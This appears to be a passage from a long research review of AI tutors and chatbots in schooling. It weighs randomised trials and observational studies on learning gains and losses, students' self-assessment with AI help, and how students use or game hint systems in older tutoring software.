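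A week later, the students took a short test. On the main type of question they had practised under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those who had used the AI tutor were right, compared with 37.0% of those who had not. The two groups did almost equally well on a matching question about a topic they had not practised, which suggests that any gain came from the practice. The three-point gain may be due to chance (*p* = 0.065). It is also small, but so was the benefit of practising at all, which was about four points for students with neither the AI tutor nor the mastery rule. Without the rule, the AI tutor made no clear difference.

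Among students without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three answers in a row right by 29 percentage points, but it did not raise their scores a week later. Some of the streaks were probably luck, since a student with a 50% chance of getting each question right has about an even chance of getting three in a row right somewhere in ten attempts.

### In lessons with a teacher

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) found a clearer benefit in a longer trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students aged 13 and over in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their maths lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

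The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm gave and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

The trial tested Gemini together with pair work and new classroom devices, so some of the gain may have come from the pair work or the devices. Better teacher training cannot explain the gain, because both groups of teachers had the same training.

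Students asked Gemini directly for answers in only 5% of conversations, perhaps because they were working with a partner and a teacher was in the room. Stronger students gained more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a British trial in which human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them. These students succeeded on later topics 66% of the time, compared with 61% for students helped by human tutors alone and 56% for students given fixed hints.

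### A tutor that students ignore

A tutor can have little effect because students don't talk to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily sessions for students behind in maths. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included different practice software.

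Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This is about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have added little or nothing.

Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Students' use of the tutor did not detectably change when Khan Academy made it open automatically. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

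Younger children may need even more encouragement. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of an AI literacy tutor with elementary-school children. Oreopoulos and Low report that the children used it for only minutes a week, and that human tutors got them to use it more, but this didn't raise their achievement.

Students may use a tutor more if their teacher assigns the problems. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that students can speak to as they work on problems their teacher has assigned. About half of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona used it for at least two problems a week. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but this may be because they were keener on maths.

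### Lower grades at a university

Among the randomised trials of AI tutors, the largest loss was at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor based on GPT-4o and their own course materials to their course websites. Students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 and less certain. Students with access also took part much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations.

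However, Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor. If it lowered only its users' grades, it must have lowered them by an average of

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. By the same calculation, users' participation would have fallen by six standard deviations. Neither is believable.

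Something else must therefore explain much of the difference. Instructors who had the tutor may have changed how they taught, which would affect all their students. Chance may also explain it. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could change the result a lot, because final grades depend more on who marks them than scores on a common test do. Students in both groups could also use other chatbots. The university's provost told Palmer that the study had produced no "clear findings", which seems right. The study is weak evidence of what would happen to a child who used a tutor every day.

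### Do people give up sooner after using AI?

People may also lose the habit of working through difficulties. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with American adults, who solved fraction problems online for about 15 minutes. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

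The first experiment, with 354 people, found that those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three problems and skipped more. But the comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could meet this requirement by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the people left in the group without AI were probably stronger.

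The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI. The differences became smaller.

| Last three problems | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

In the second experiment, the difference in problems solved was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. The evidence that AI hurt people's performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues report both effects in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. But skipping is an imperfect measure of persistence, because people who have practised less find the problems harder and may skip more even if they are just as willing to try.

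The researchers had also given GPT-5 the solution to every problem, so its answers were accurate. GPT-4's mistakes may have contributed to the harm from GPT Base in Turkey, but accurate answers are evidently not enough to prevent such harm.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, so the people who asked for answers were probably not much worse at fractions. But they may have been more interested in just finishing and getting paid, and three easy problems are a poor test of that.

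### When ChatGPT helped students learn

Students have also learned more with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or other AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

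Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the immediate test and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

Students with and without ChatGPT spent about the same time on the task, but those with it spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and looking things up. Students' performance affected their pay, so they had a reason to learn. Most ChatGPT users worked with it, for example by asking for explanations. The few who had it do the work for them handed in better essays than students without it, but their advantage was gone a week later. This comparison is very uncertain because there were probably fewer than ten such students.

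In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found a similar benefit for 334 university students studying a textbook for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Surprisingly, students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read on their own.

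The results for fractions and for new topics may differ because the students had to learn different things. A chatbot can give a student the information she needs to know what gene editing is, but to get better at fractions she needs to work some out herself. Requiring students to read first is also different from requiring them to attempt a problem first, so the result from Fischer and colleagues doesn't show that attempting problems is a waste of time.

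### Homework over two years

Experiments that last an hour or a few weeks could miss effects that build up. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. The students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in a student's scores after starting to use AI with the change in other students' scores over the same period.

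After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell by 30%, from 64 minutes to 45 according to The Decoder. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, but the full loss took about two years to appear.

Strömberg and colleagues found that most of the losses were among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing the homework. AI users who spent about as long on homework as students without AI lost little. The losses were especially large for "junior" students, which probably means those in the lower grades.

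No one assigned these students to use AI, so it may not have caused the whole decline. A student who is losing interest in school may both start using AI for homework and do worse in exams. Comparing each student with their own earlier scores accounts for fixed differences between students, but not for a change in attitude around the time they start using AI. Even so, better homework and worse exams are what one would expect if students were handing in work they hadn't done.

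### Word problems, graphs and age

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same behaviour in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, between 2015 and 2025. The records did not show who was using AI, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and get an answer in seconds, but a graph problem requires her to read a plot and move things on the screen, so there is no text to paste.

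The table shows how much the time spent on word problems had changed, relative to graph problems, by the third quarter of 2025. For example, if both kinds of problem took ten minutes before ChatGPT, and word problems now took six minutes and graph problems nine, the relative fall would be a third, because 6/9 is two-thirds. A change that affected all of maths, such as a faster website, could explain the minute saved on graph problems. In the actual data, the time students spent on graph problems stayed stable, and nearly all of the change was in word problems.

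| Students | Change in time on word problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the later fall in time did not continue an earlier trend. AI could also have made students faster by teaching them to solve word problems well. To check this, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a college placement test that some students took with supervision and others took without it. Time on word problems fell by about 12% among unsupervised students but did not change among supervised students.

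Supervised students also did worse on word problems than before, with their odds of a correct answer falling by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who used to have a 60% chance of being right would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI. The supervised result covers only college students, so it does not show the size of any loss among younger students.

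The grade 5 result suggests that few children of about ten were using AI to get through word problems, perhaps because they had less access to it or worked with an adult nearby. AI might still harm them if they used it as older students do. The result may also be out of date, since most of the 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey had used AI for schoolwork. If the Chinese losses were larger in the lower grades, younger students may be less likely to have AI do their homework but lose more when they do.

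### What could explain the split?

Students' work with AI is a poor guide to what they have learned. In each row of the table, students did better while they had AI, but their later results were better in some rows and worse in others.

| Study and tool | Work with AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about level |
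| Oreopoulos and colleagues, NUMI with mastery rule | 8.5 points more likely to be right after a mistake | 3 points higher, perhaps by chance |
| Contractor and Reyes, ChatGPT and other AI | essays 0.34 standard deviations better | test scores 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Strömberg and colleagues, AI for homework | 18% higher | 20% lower on monthly exams |

The best evidence that a tutor's design matters comes from a study in Turkey, because Bastani and colleagues decided which students got guardrails. The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but they did not help students learn more than they would have without AI. The NUMI trial suggests that students can learn a little more with a tutor than without one if they have a reason to work through its help.

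How students use AI probably matters at least as much. In the fraction experiment, the essay experiment and the Chinese homework data, students who seemed to have AI do the work did worse later than those who used it in other ways. But the students in all three studies chose how to use it. Those who ask for explanations instead of answers might learn more anyway, and even together the studies can't rule that out.

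The effect also depends on what AI replaces. In Turkey, GPT Base replaced students' own attempts at problems, and they learned less. In the NUMI trial, the tutor replaced a worked solution, which already gave students some help, so there was less to gain. In Sierra Leone, Gemini became part of lessons that a teacher still planned and led. This fits the findings of Strohmaier and colleagues, who combined 37 studies of AI in maths. Benefits were larger when AI added to a teacher's instruction than when it replaced that instruction, and larger in group, teacher-led or tutoring settings than when students worked individually.

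The average benefit across the 37 studies was 0.52 standard deviations, much larger than the gains in the Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials. The studies had only about 160 participants each, and many studies in this field are short and exploratory. Strohmaier and colleagues found no evidence that researchers were leaving disappointing results unpublished. But a school that gives every student a chatbot should not expect a gain that large, because in a short study someone makes sure that students use the chatbot.

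Age is the hardest difference to judge because younger students also tended to be supervised more closely. In these trials they mostly used AI in class, with tools that a teacher or researcher had chosen, while the older students in the ALEKS and Chinese data could often use any chatbot they liked at home. Strohmaier and colleagues found moderate evidence of larger benefits in primary schools, but that may also reflect closer supervision. To separate the effects of age and supervision, researchers would have to give ten-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds the same tutor, both in class and at home, and test them later without it.

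## Could constant AI help distort a child's sense of what they know?

It could, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from teenagers and adults, who often overrate work they have done with AI. When researchers ask them what they could do without it, though, their answers are sometimes no more inflated than anyone else's. The worry about children in particular also depends on the argument that they have to try things alone to find out what they can do.

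### Not noticing a loss

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the students in the Turkish trial who did worse on the exam after practising with GPT Base, the plain chatbot, felt they had learned as much as their peers. Students who used GPT Tutor, the version with guardrails, thought they had done significantly better than students without AI, but their scores were about the same. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, adds that even high achievers were too optimistic.

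Suppose the students without AI thought they had scored 60 out of 100, and were right. The GPT Base students would then have thought they had scored about 60 when they had scored about 50. The GPT Tutor students might have thought they had scored 66 when they had scored 60. Both groups would be overconfident, but probably for different reasons. The GPT Base students didn't notice that they had learned less. The GPT Tutor students had the highest practice marks and may have taken them as a sign of what they could do alone.

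These are broad judgements about a whole course of practice, so they say something about calibration and nothing about resolution.

### Overrating the person and the AI together

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 American adults 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test, with ChatGPT next to each problem. Everyone had to consult it at least once per problem. They solved an average of 13.0 problems, compared with 9.5 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked unaided. But the ChatGPT users thought they had solved 16.5, overestimating their score by about as much as they had outscored the earlier sample.

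Before and after the test, participants also estimated how many problems they would solve without ChatGPT and how many ChatGPT would solve without them.

| Out of 20 problems | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person alone | 11.6 | 11.6 | not tested (9.5 in the earlier sample) |

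The figures in the last row, which matter most for unassisted self-assessment, hardly changed. Working with ChatGPT for most of an hour did not make people think they were better at logic. They may have overrated their unaided ability, but if so, they already did before they started. They misjudged the joint score, probably because they thought ChatGPT could solve about four more problems than it could.

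They were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that most people rarely asked ChatGPT more than one thing per problem. Many pasted in the question and took the answer, which gave them little reason to feel surer of one answer than another.

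Trying harder to judge one's own performance does not seem to help. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment with 452 people, some with ChatGPT and some without. The researchers offered a bonus for accurately estimating one's own score, but those with ChatGPT still overestimated theirs.

### When people predict what they can do alone

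Three studies asked people about their results without AI, and none of them found that using AI made people overconfident.

Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, had students watch a statistics lecture and then practise with AI available throughout, with AI available only after a delay, or with no AI. Everyone then predicted their score on a test they would take without help. The students with constant AI predicted lower scores than those without AI, although earlier research on outside help had suggested they would be overconfident. Practising with AI also impaired their learning, so their lower predictions were at least in the right direction.

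In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) asked 704 British adults to practise ten fraction problems and then predict how many of six new ones they would solve alone. During practice, people with an ordinary AI assistant solved 77% of the problems that counted, compared with 68% for people without one. On average, every group then underestimated how many new problems it would solve. If people with the assistant had credited the extra nine points to their own skill, they should have overestimated instead. The researchers also found no significant differences between the groups in calibration or resolution.

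After the unaided test a week later, the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment estimated their own score and what they would have scored in the other group. Those who had used AI were roughly accurate about how much it had helped them, while those who had not used it overestimated the benefit. Experience with AI does not always make people's estimates accurate, however. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of experienced software developers who believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

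Unlike the Turkish students, these students and adults did not misjudge themselves, likely in part because they had better evidence of what they could do. Contractor and Reyes's students had just sat a test without AI. In the fraction experiment, everyone saw the correct solution after each problem, and the assistant gave a full answer only if someone asked for one. Only 39% of the people with the ordinary assistant ever asked for one, so most had plenty of chances to try a problem and see how they had done.

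*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) offers a theory that fits this explanation. In this theory, AI improves people's work more than their understanding, and people judge themselves partly by their work. They should therefore be less affected if they have another sign of their ability, such as a test result. Koch acknowledges that the direct evidence covers only a few kinds of task. Ballotti's students also did not get the boost in confidence that the theory would predict.

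AI can also affect judgement without improving the work. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 342 Chinese undergraduates answered questions and rated their confidence. Two-thirds of them then consulted ChatGPT before giving a final answer. Open use of ChatGPT raised their confidence, and they accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations. Students were often mistaken about how much they had relied on it. A student who doesn't realise that ChatGPT changed her mind cannot allow for its influence when she judges her own knowledge. People who have used Google sometimes make a similar mistake and credit their own memory. When Ren asked students to reflect briefly before their final answer, they judged their reliance more accurately and accepted only 40% of the wrong recommendations.

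Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. If children learn from other people what being sure feels like, as Heyes and colleagues propose, a tutor that always sounds certain could make them overconfident. But the experiment did not involve children, and the theory is uncertain.

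### Students who wanted to be checked

An AI tutor could correct a student's self-assessment if she asked it to test her. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*, studied whether teenagers do this. The University of Tübingen researchers gave 98 German ninth-graders an AI tutor to prepare for a maths exam. Before starting, the students chose what they wanted from it. About 70% wanted it to check their understanding, and only 12% wanted just the final solutions.

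The researchers then used another AI model to classify the students' 808 messages. On average, 73% of a student's messages were requests for help. Only 5.7% were monitoring messages, such as those saying what the student had not understood, and 3.4% evaluated the tutor's answers. More than half of the students sent no monitoring messages.

The 70% and 5.7% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of students and the second is a share of messages. The typical student sent only seven messages, so even one monitoring message would have been 14% of them. A student can also notice that she is confused without typing it. Requests for a check are the closest match to wanting one, and they made up 16% of all requests for help. But the typical student made none, and students who had said they wanted a check were not reliably more likely to ask for one.

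Among students who wanted final answers, 46% of requests were for finished answers, compared with 19% among everyone else. But this group was very small. The published percentages fit a total of 76 students, not 98, which would put only nine in the group. People also hadn't finished checking the AI model's classifications.

The students scored 67.5% on a test before the session and 56.9% on one afterwards, but this does not show that the tutor did harm. The first test had three questions on linear and quadratic equations, while the second was about mathematical modelling, which may have been harder. There was also no group without the tutor, so the scores might have fallen as much, or more, with a textbook.

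### The argument about children

None of these studies tested younger children, and most lasted an hour or two. The case for expecting a lasting effect on children has four premises:

1. Children learn to judge themselves by trying things without help and seeing how they did.
2. A tutor that is always available reduces how often they do this.
3. They do not make up for it elsewhere.
4. What they miss has a lasting effect.

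If all four are true, a child who grows up with constant AI help will become an adult who is worse at judging what she can do alone. This could happen even if the tutor is excellent and the child is keen.

### Do children learn this by trying alone?

Children probably learn to judge themselves partly by trying alone and seeing the result. The comparison feedback in Bern gave seven-year-olds this experience and seems to have helped them a little.

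This may not be the main way children learn to judge what they know. The same practice did not reliably help kindergarteners. Some of the improvement with age may come from knowing more, which a good tutor could speed up, and children may also learn from adults who talk about being unsure. No study has measured separately how much each contributes to ordinary development.

Even if trying alone is essential, a child may not need to do it very often. Suppose a girl can solve 60% of her maths problems without help. If she judges her ability by her record on *n* typical problems, chance alone will usually put her record off by about

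√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*).

| Problems tried alone | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 200 | 3 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 20 | 11 points |
| 5 | 22 points |

If a tutor takes over half of a child's 200 problems, she can still judge her own ability almost as well, but if it takes over all but five, she can judge it much less well. So the worry is much stronger for a child who hardly ever works alone than for one who often gets help. Resolution probably takes more practice than judging overall ability, because she has to learn which feelings go with right answers, not just how many of her answers are right.

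The calculation also assumes that the problems she tries alone are typical, which they may not be. Suppose half of her problems are easy, and she solves 90% of those alone, while she solves 30% of the hard ones. Her true ability is still 60%. If she takes every hard problem to the tutor, her success rate on the problems she tries alone will be 90%, no matter how many she does. She can avoid this mistake by counting each request for help as a problem she might have failed, but a child who asks out of habit has little reason to do so.

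### Does a tutor reduce attempts?

People who have an AI tutor do not always use it much. Many students with Khanmigo ignored it on most days, and in the fraction experiment, people with the ordinary assistant asked for the full answer on an average of only 18% of the problems. In the Chinese homework study, however, most of the students who used AI seemed to be letting it do the work.

Žnidarič and colleagues describe how AI could discourage a child from attempting a problem even when the child means to try. Struggling with a problem is a signal to slow down and check, and an instant, fluent answer removes that signal. This account is plausible but not established, since most of the AI studies in their review relied on self-reports.

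Experiments with human helpers provide better evidence about young children. Leonard and colleagues (2021) had an adult take over a difficult puzzle from four- and five-year-olds and finish it for them. These children then gave up sooner on a new task than children whose puzzles the adult had not taken over. The takeover seems to have made them less persistent, and a child who gives up sooner finds out less about what she could have done.

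Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) found that good teaching can also narrow what children try. They gave preschoolers a toy with several functions, such as squeaking and lighting up. The children played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions when an adult deliberately taught them one than when an adult seemed to find it by accident. Their behavior was reasonable, because if a teacher who knows the toy shows you only one function, you can infer that there is probably nothing else worth finding.

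A tutor that demonstrates a method might have the same effect, if children see it as a knowledgeable teacher. But in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) found that preschoolers explored a toy freely when an adult addressed them as a teacher would but let them discover how it worked. The demonstration seems to have narrowed children's exploration, rather than the presence of a teacher.

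Together, these experiments support the premise for a tutor that finishes problems or shows how to do them, but give less reason to worry about one that asks a question and waits. They measured persistence and exploration over a few minutes, with a person as the helper, and did not measure what children thought they could do.

A child can also learn about her own ability from a problem she solved with help. If she needed three hints last week and one today, she is getting better. The Turkish students who used GPT Tutor needed to judge their progress from their hints in this way, and they seem not to have done it well.

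### Do children get the practice elsewhere?

Most children still do a great deal without AI. They answer questions in class, sit tests, play games and argue with their brothers and sisters. If a child uses an AI tutor only for homework, school may provide all the results she needs to judge what she knows.

However, the results have to come from the subject in question. Resolution mostly does not carry over from one subject to another, at least among undergraduates, so a boy who can judge which penalties he will save may be unable to judge which fractions he can add. A child who uses a tutor for maths therefore needs to do some maths without it.

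She also needs to act on the results. Regular closed-book exams did not prevent the losses among the Chinese students who used AI for homework. The students may have realised they were getting worse and decided the free time was worth it, or they may have blamed the exams. The study did not measure what they thought of their own ability, so we cannot tell from their scores whether they were overconfident.

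Some children understand the danger. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, nine-year-old Ava says that if AI did your homework, "then you won't get any practice". But the German ninth-graders also had good intentions, most of which had no clear effect on what they asked the tutor.

Children may not seek out unaided practice even if they know it is good for them, and they are more likely to get it if a teacher or parent arranges it. The premise that a child rarely works without AI therefore depends on the school. It is fairly plausible for a child whose schoolwork is mostly homework on a laptop, but implausible for one who has a short paper quiz every Friday.

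### Would the effect last?

This is the weakest part of the argument, because there is no good evidence of an age after which people can no longer learn to judge what they know. The training experiment cited by Koriat and Ackerman showed that adults can still learn what a feeling of ease means. A teenager who has relied on a tutor for years might do worse than she expected in her first exam without it and adjust her expectations within a week.

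That would correct her calibration, though one bad mark would do little to improve her resolution. And if she stopped studying fractions too early at ten because she thought she had mastered them, she may still find algebra difficult at thirteen, even if by then she judges her own knowledge perfectly.

A long-term study could settle much of this, but no published study seems to have followed children over several years and measured both how much they use AI and how well they judge their unaided ability. The Chinese homework study comes closest in length, while the Turkish trial measured only short-term results. Research on more promising designs has the same limitation. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, about disadvantaged students who had AI-supported mentoring, suggests that AI can support students' control of their own learning if it isn't allowed to supply answers, but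 calls for longer follow-up.

### "Parents have always helped"

One reason to doubt this is that children have always had help. Parents explain homework, older sisters give away answers, and some families pay for a tutor several times a week. Children with attentive parents do not seem to grow up unable to judge what they know.

A parent's help often leaves a child plenty to do. In *Natural Variability in Parent-Child Puzzle Play at Home*, children did puzzles with a parent for about ten minutes, and each child made between 12 and 81 attempts to place a piece. Children tried again after a failure on 250 occasions, and 66% of these eventually ended in success. A parent who had placed the piece after each failure would have finished the puzzle sooner, but the child would not have learned that trying again usually works.

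This is good evidence against the idea that help is harmful in itself, but it is less reassuring about a helper that is always available. Parents can see when a child is stuck and when she is just bored. They also have other things to do, such as cooking dinner, so children must try many things alone, whether or not anybody intended it as a lesson. Some of the inconvenience of human help may be useful, as Fisher and Oppenheimer's experiments with delayed help suggest.

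The experiment by Leonard and colleagues is another reason not to take too much comfort from history, because the helpers who made children less persistent were people. Some parents may already be weakening their children's self-assessment by helping too much. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing children who have a lot of private tutoring with similar children who have none. If the tutored children judged their unaided ability just as well, there would be less reason to worry about AI. The comparison would need to account for the many other differences between families who pay for tutors and those who don't.

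### More feedback than any classroom

A stronger reply is that an AI tutor could give children far more of the experience they need. A teacher with 25 pupils and a 50-minute lesson has two minutes for each of them. A child may wait days to get her homework back, and by then she has forgotten how sure she was of her answers. An AI tutor can mark each answer immediately and record how confident she said she was.

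Some evidence suggests that AI study materials can help people judge what they know. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) had people read science passages and then either reread them, read a study guide written by ChatGPT, or fill in the blanks in a ChatGPT guide. Those who filled in blanks were less overconfident afterwards than either of the other groups and had a better idea of which passages they had understood, though their overall test scores were no higher.

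ChatGPT wrote both guides, so the benefit probably came from filling in the blanks, much as answering before searching seems to help adults. This supports both the reply and the premise that people learn from their own attempts. AI can give children more chances to attempt an answer, but they still have to do it themselves.

The tutor's answers also have to be correct. In the 2023 Turkish trial, GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, according to Dolan's 2026 article. A child who checked her work against a tutor like that would often have heard that a right answer was wrong. Current models are much better at school mathematics, so this objection is much weaker there, but it still applies to work that is harder to mark, such as an essay.

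The reply therefore shows that constant AI help need not distort a child's self-assessment, but not what will happen to children who use the chatbots they already have. Most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general tools, which usually answer a question without first asking how sure the student is. Few of the German students asked their tutor to test them, though they could have done so at any point.

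### If the tool is always there

The most radical reply is that unaided ability no longer matters much. A child born today may never be without AI for more than an hour. On this view, she needs to know what she can do with the tool and can safely lose track of what she can do alone.

This reply has some merit, since schools already teach fewer of the skills that machines have taken over. But people also misjudge what they can do with AI. The adults who used ChatGPT overestimated their score with it by three and a half problems out of 20. Anyone who accepts the reply should be just as worried about self-assessment, but of what people can do with AI rather than alone.

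Judging the joint ability well also turns out to require some knowledge of one's own. ChatGPT solved 68% of the logic problems alone, and people without it solved 47%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about

0.32 × 0.53 ≈ 17%

of the problems. A person who always knew whether to trust herself or ChatGPT would then get the other 83% right, or 16.6 problems out of 20. This is almost exactly what participants thought they had achieved. They actually solved 13.0, slightly fewer than ChatGPT did without them.

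The real limit is probably lower than 16.6, because people and ChatGPT are likely to fail on the same hard problems. But people can score higher than ChatGPT alone only by overruling it when it is wrong and they are right, which requires being able to tell which of their own answers are right. Overconfidence can also be a problem. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject good advice from AI.

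As AI improves, it will make fewer mistakes, and accepting its answers will make sense for many tasks. Homework is different because its purpose is to change what the child can do. To decide whether to do another page of fractions, a ten-year-old has to know whether she can add them herself, and she can't learn that from the tutor's correct answer.

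## What have tutoring systems taught children about asking for help?

Tutoring programs have offered hints at the click of a button for decades, and many students use the hints badly. Software can get students to ask for help more sensibly, and the improvement sometimes lasts for weeks after the software stops correcting them. But this improvement has not reliably led to more learning, and there is little evidence that these programs make children better at judging what they know.

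### Hints that end in the answer

In a step-based tutor, a student enters each step of her solution and the program checks it before she goes on. The best-known examples are the Cognitive Tutors, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for subjects such as geometry and algebra.

Suppose a student has to solve 2(*x* + 1) = 8 and doesn't know how to start. The first hint might suggest getting rid of the brackets. If she clicks again, the second might suggest dividing both sides by 2, and the last gives her the line to write, *x* + 1 = 4. The early hints are vague so that she gets no more help than she needs, and the last one contains the answer so that she can always continue.

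In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported how students used the hints in a geometry tutor. Students often went without help on steps they kept getting wrong. When they did ask, many clicked straight through to the last hint and copied the answer. Going without help may be a failure of monitoring, because the student doesn't realise she is lost. But a student who clicks through to the answer may know she is lost and just want to finish.

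In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues called this kind of behaviour "gaming the system". A student games a tutor when she gets right answers by exploiting its feedback and help instead of working out the problem. She might click quickly through the hints, or enter 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts a number. According to *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, 10% to 40% of students gamed at least some of the time in the systems researchers had studied.

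Students who gamed more learned less. Gaming frequency was as closely related to final test scores as prior knowledge was, and Baker and colleagues found that no other off-task behaviour was nearly as strongly linked to poor learning. Gaming may not have caused the low scores, because students who find geometry hopeless may both game more and learn less. But later research found that students tended to learn less from the specific steps they gamed, which is harder to explain that way.

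*Effect of Gamification on Gamers* describes research in which gaming a tutoring system was more closely tied to frustration than to general disengagement. Students who gamed the system were not especially likely to stop working and do something else, and some may have tried the problem first and given up. A student with a general chatbot doesn't need to game it, because she can get the answer by asking.

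### Asking better without learning more

Aleven and his colleagues tried to teach students to use hints well. They first wrote if-then rules describing what a good help-seeker would do. If a step looks familiar, she tries it. If it doesn't, she asks for a hint or looks up the relevant theorem. She reads each hint before asking for another and stops when she knows what to do. If she makes a mistake she can't explain, she asks for help instead of guessing again.

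An add-on called the Help Tutor applied rules about seeking help as students worked on geometry, and told them when they broke one. The rules depend on the program's estimate of how well a student knows the skill. It is an error to ask for a hint on a step she has mastered, or to guess on a step she has hardly begun to learn.

*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies of the Help Tutor, with 58 and 67 students. In both, students sought help better while they were using the tutor. The second study added lessons on help-seeking and support for self-assessment, and its students' improvement carried over to new geometry material during the following month, after the support had ended. Few studies of any kind have shown a metacognitive habit lasting that long.

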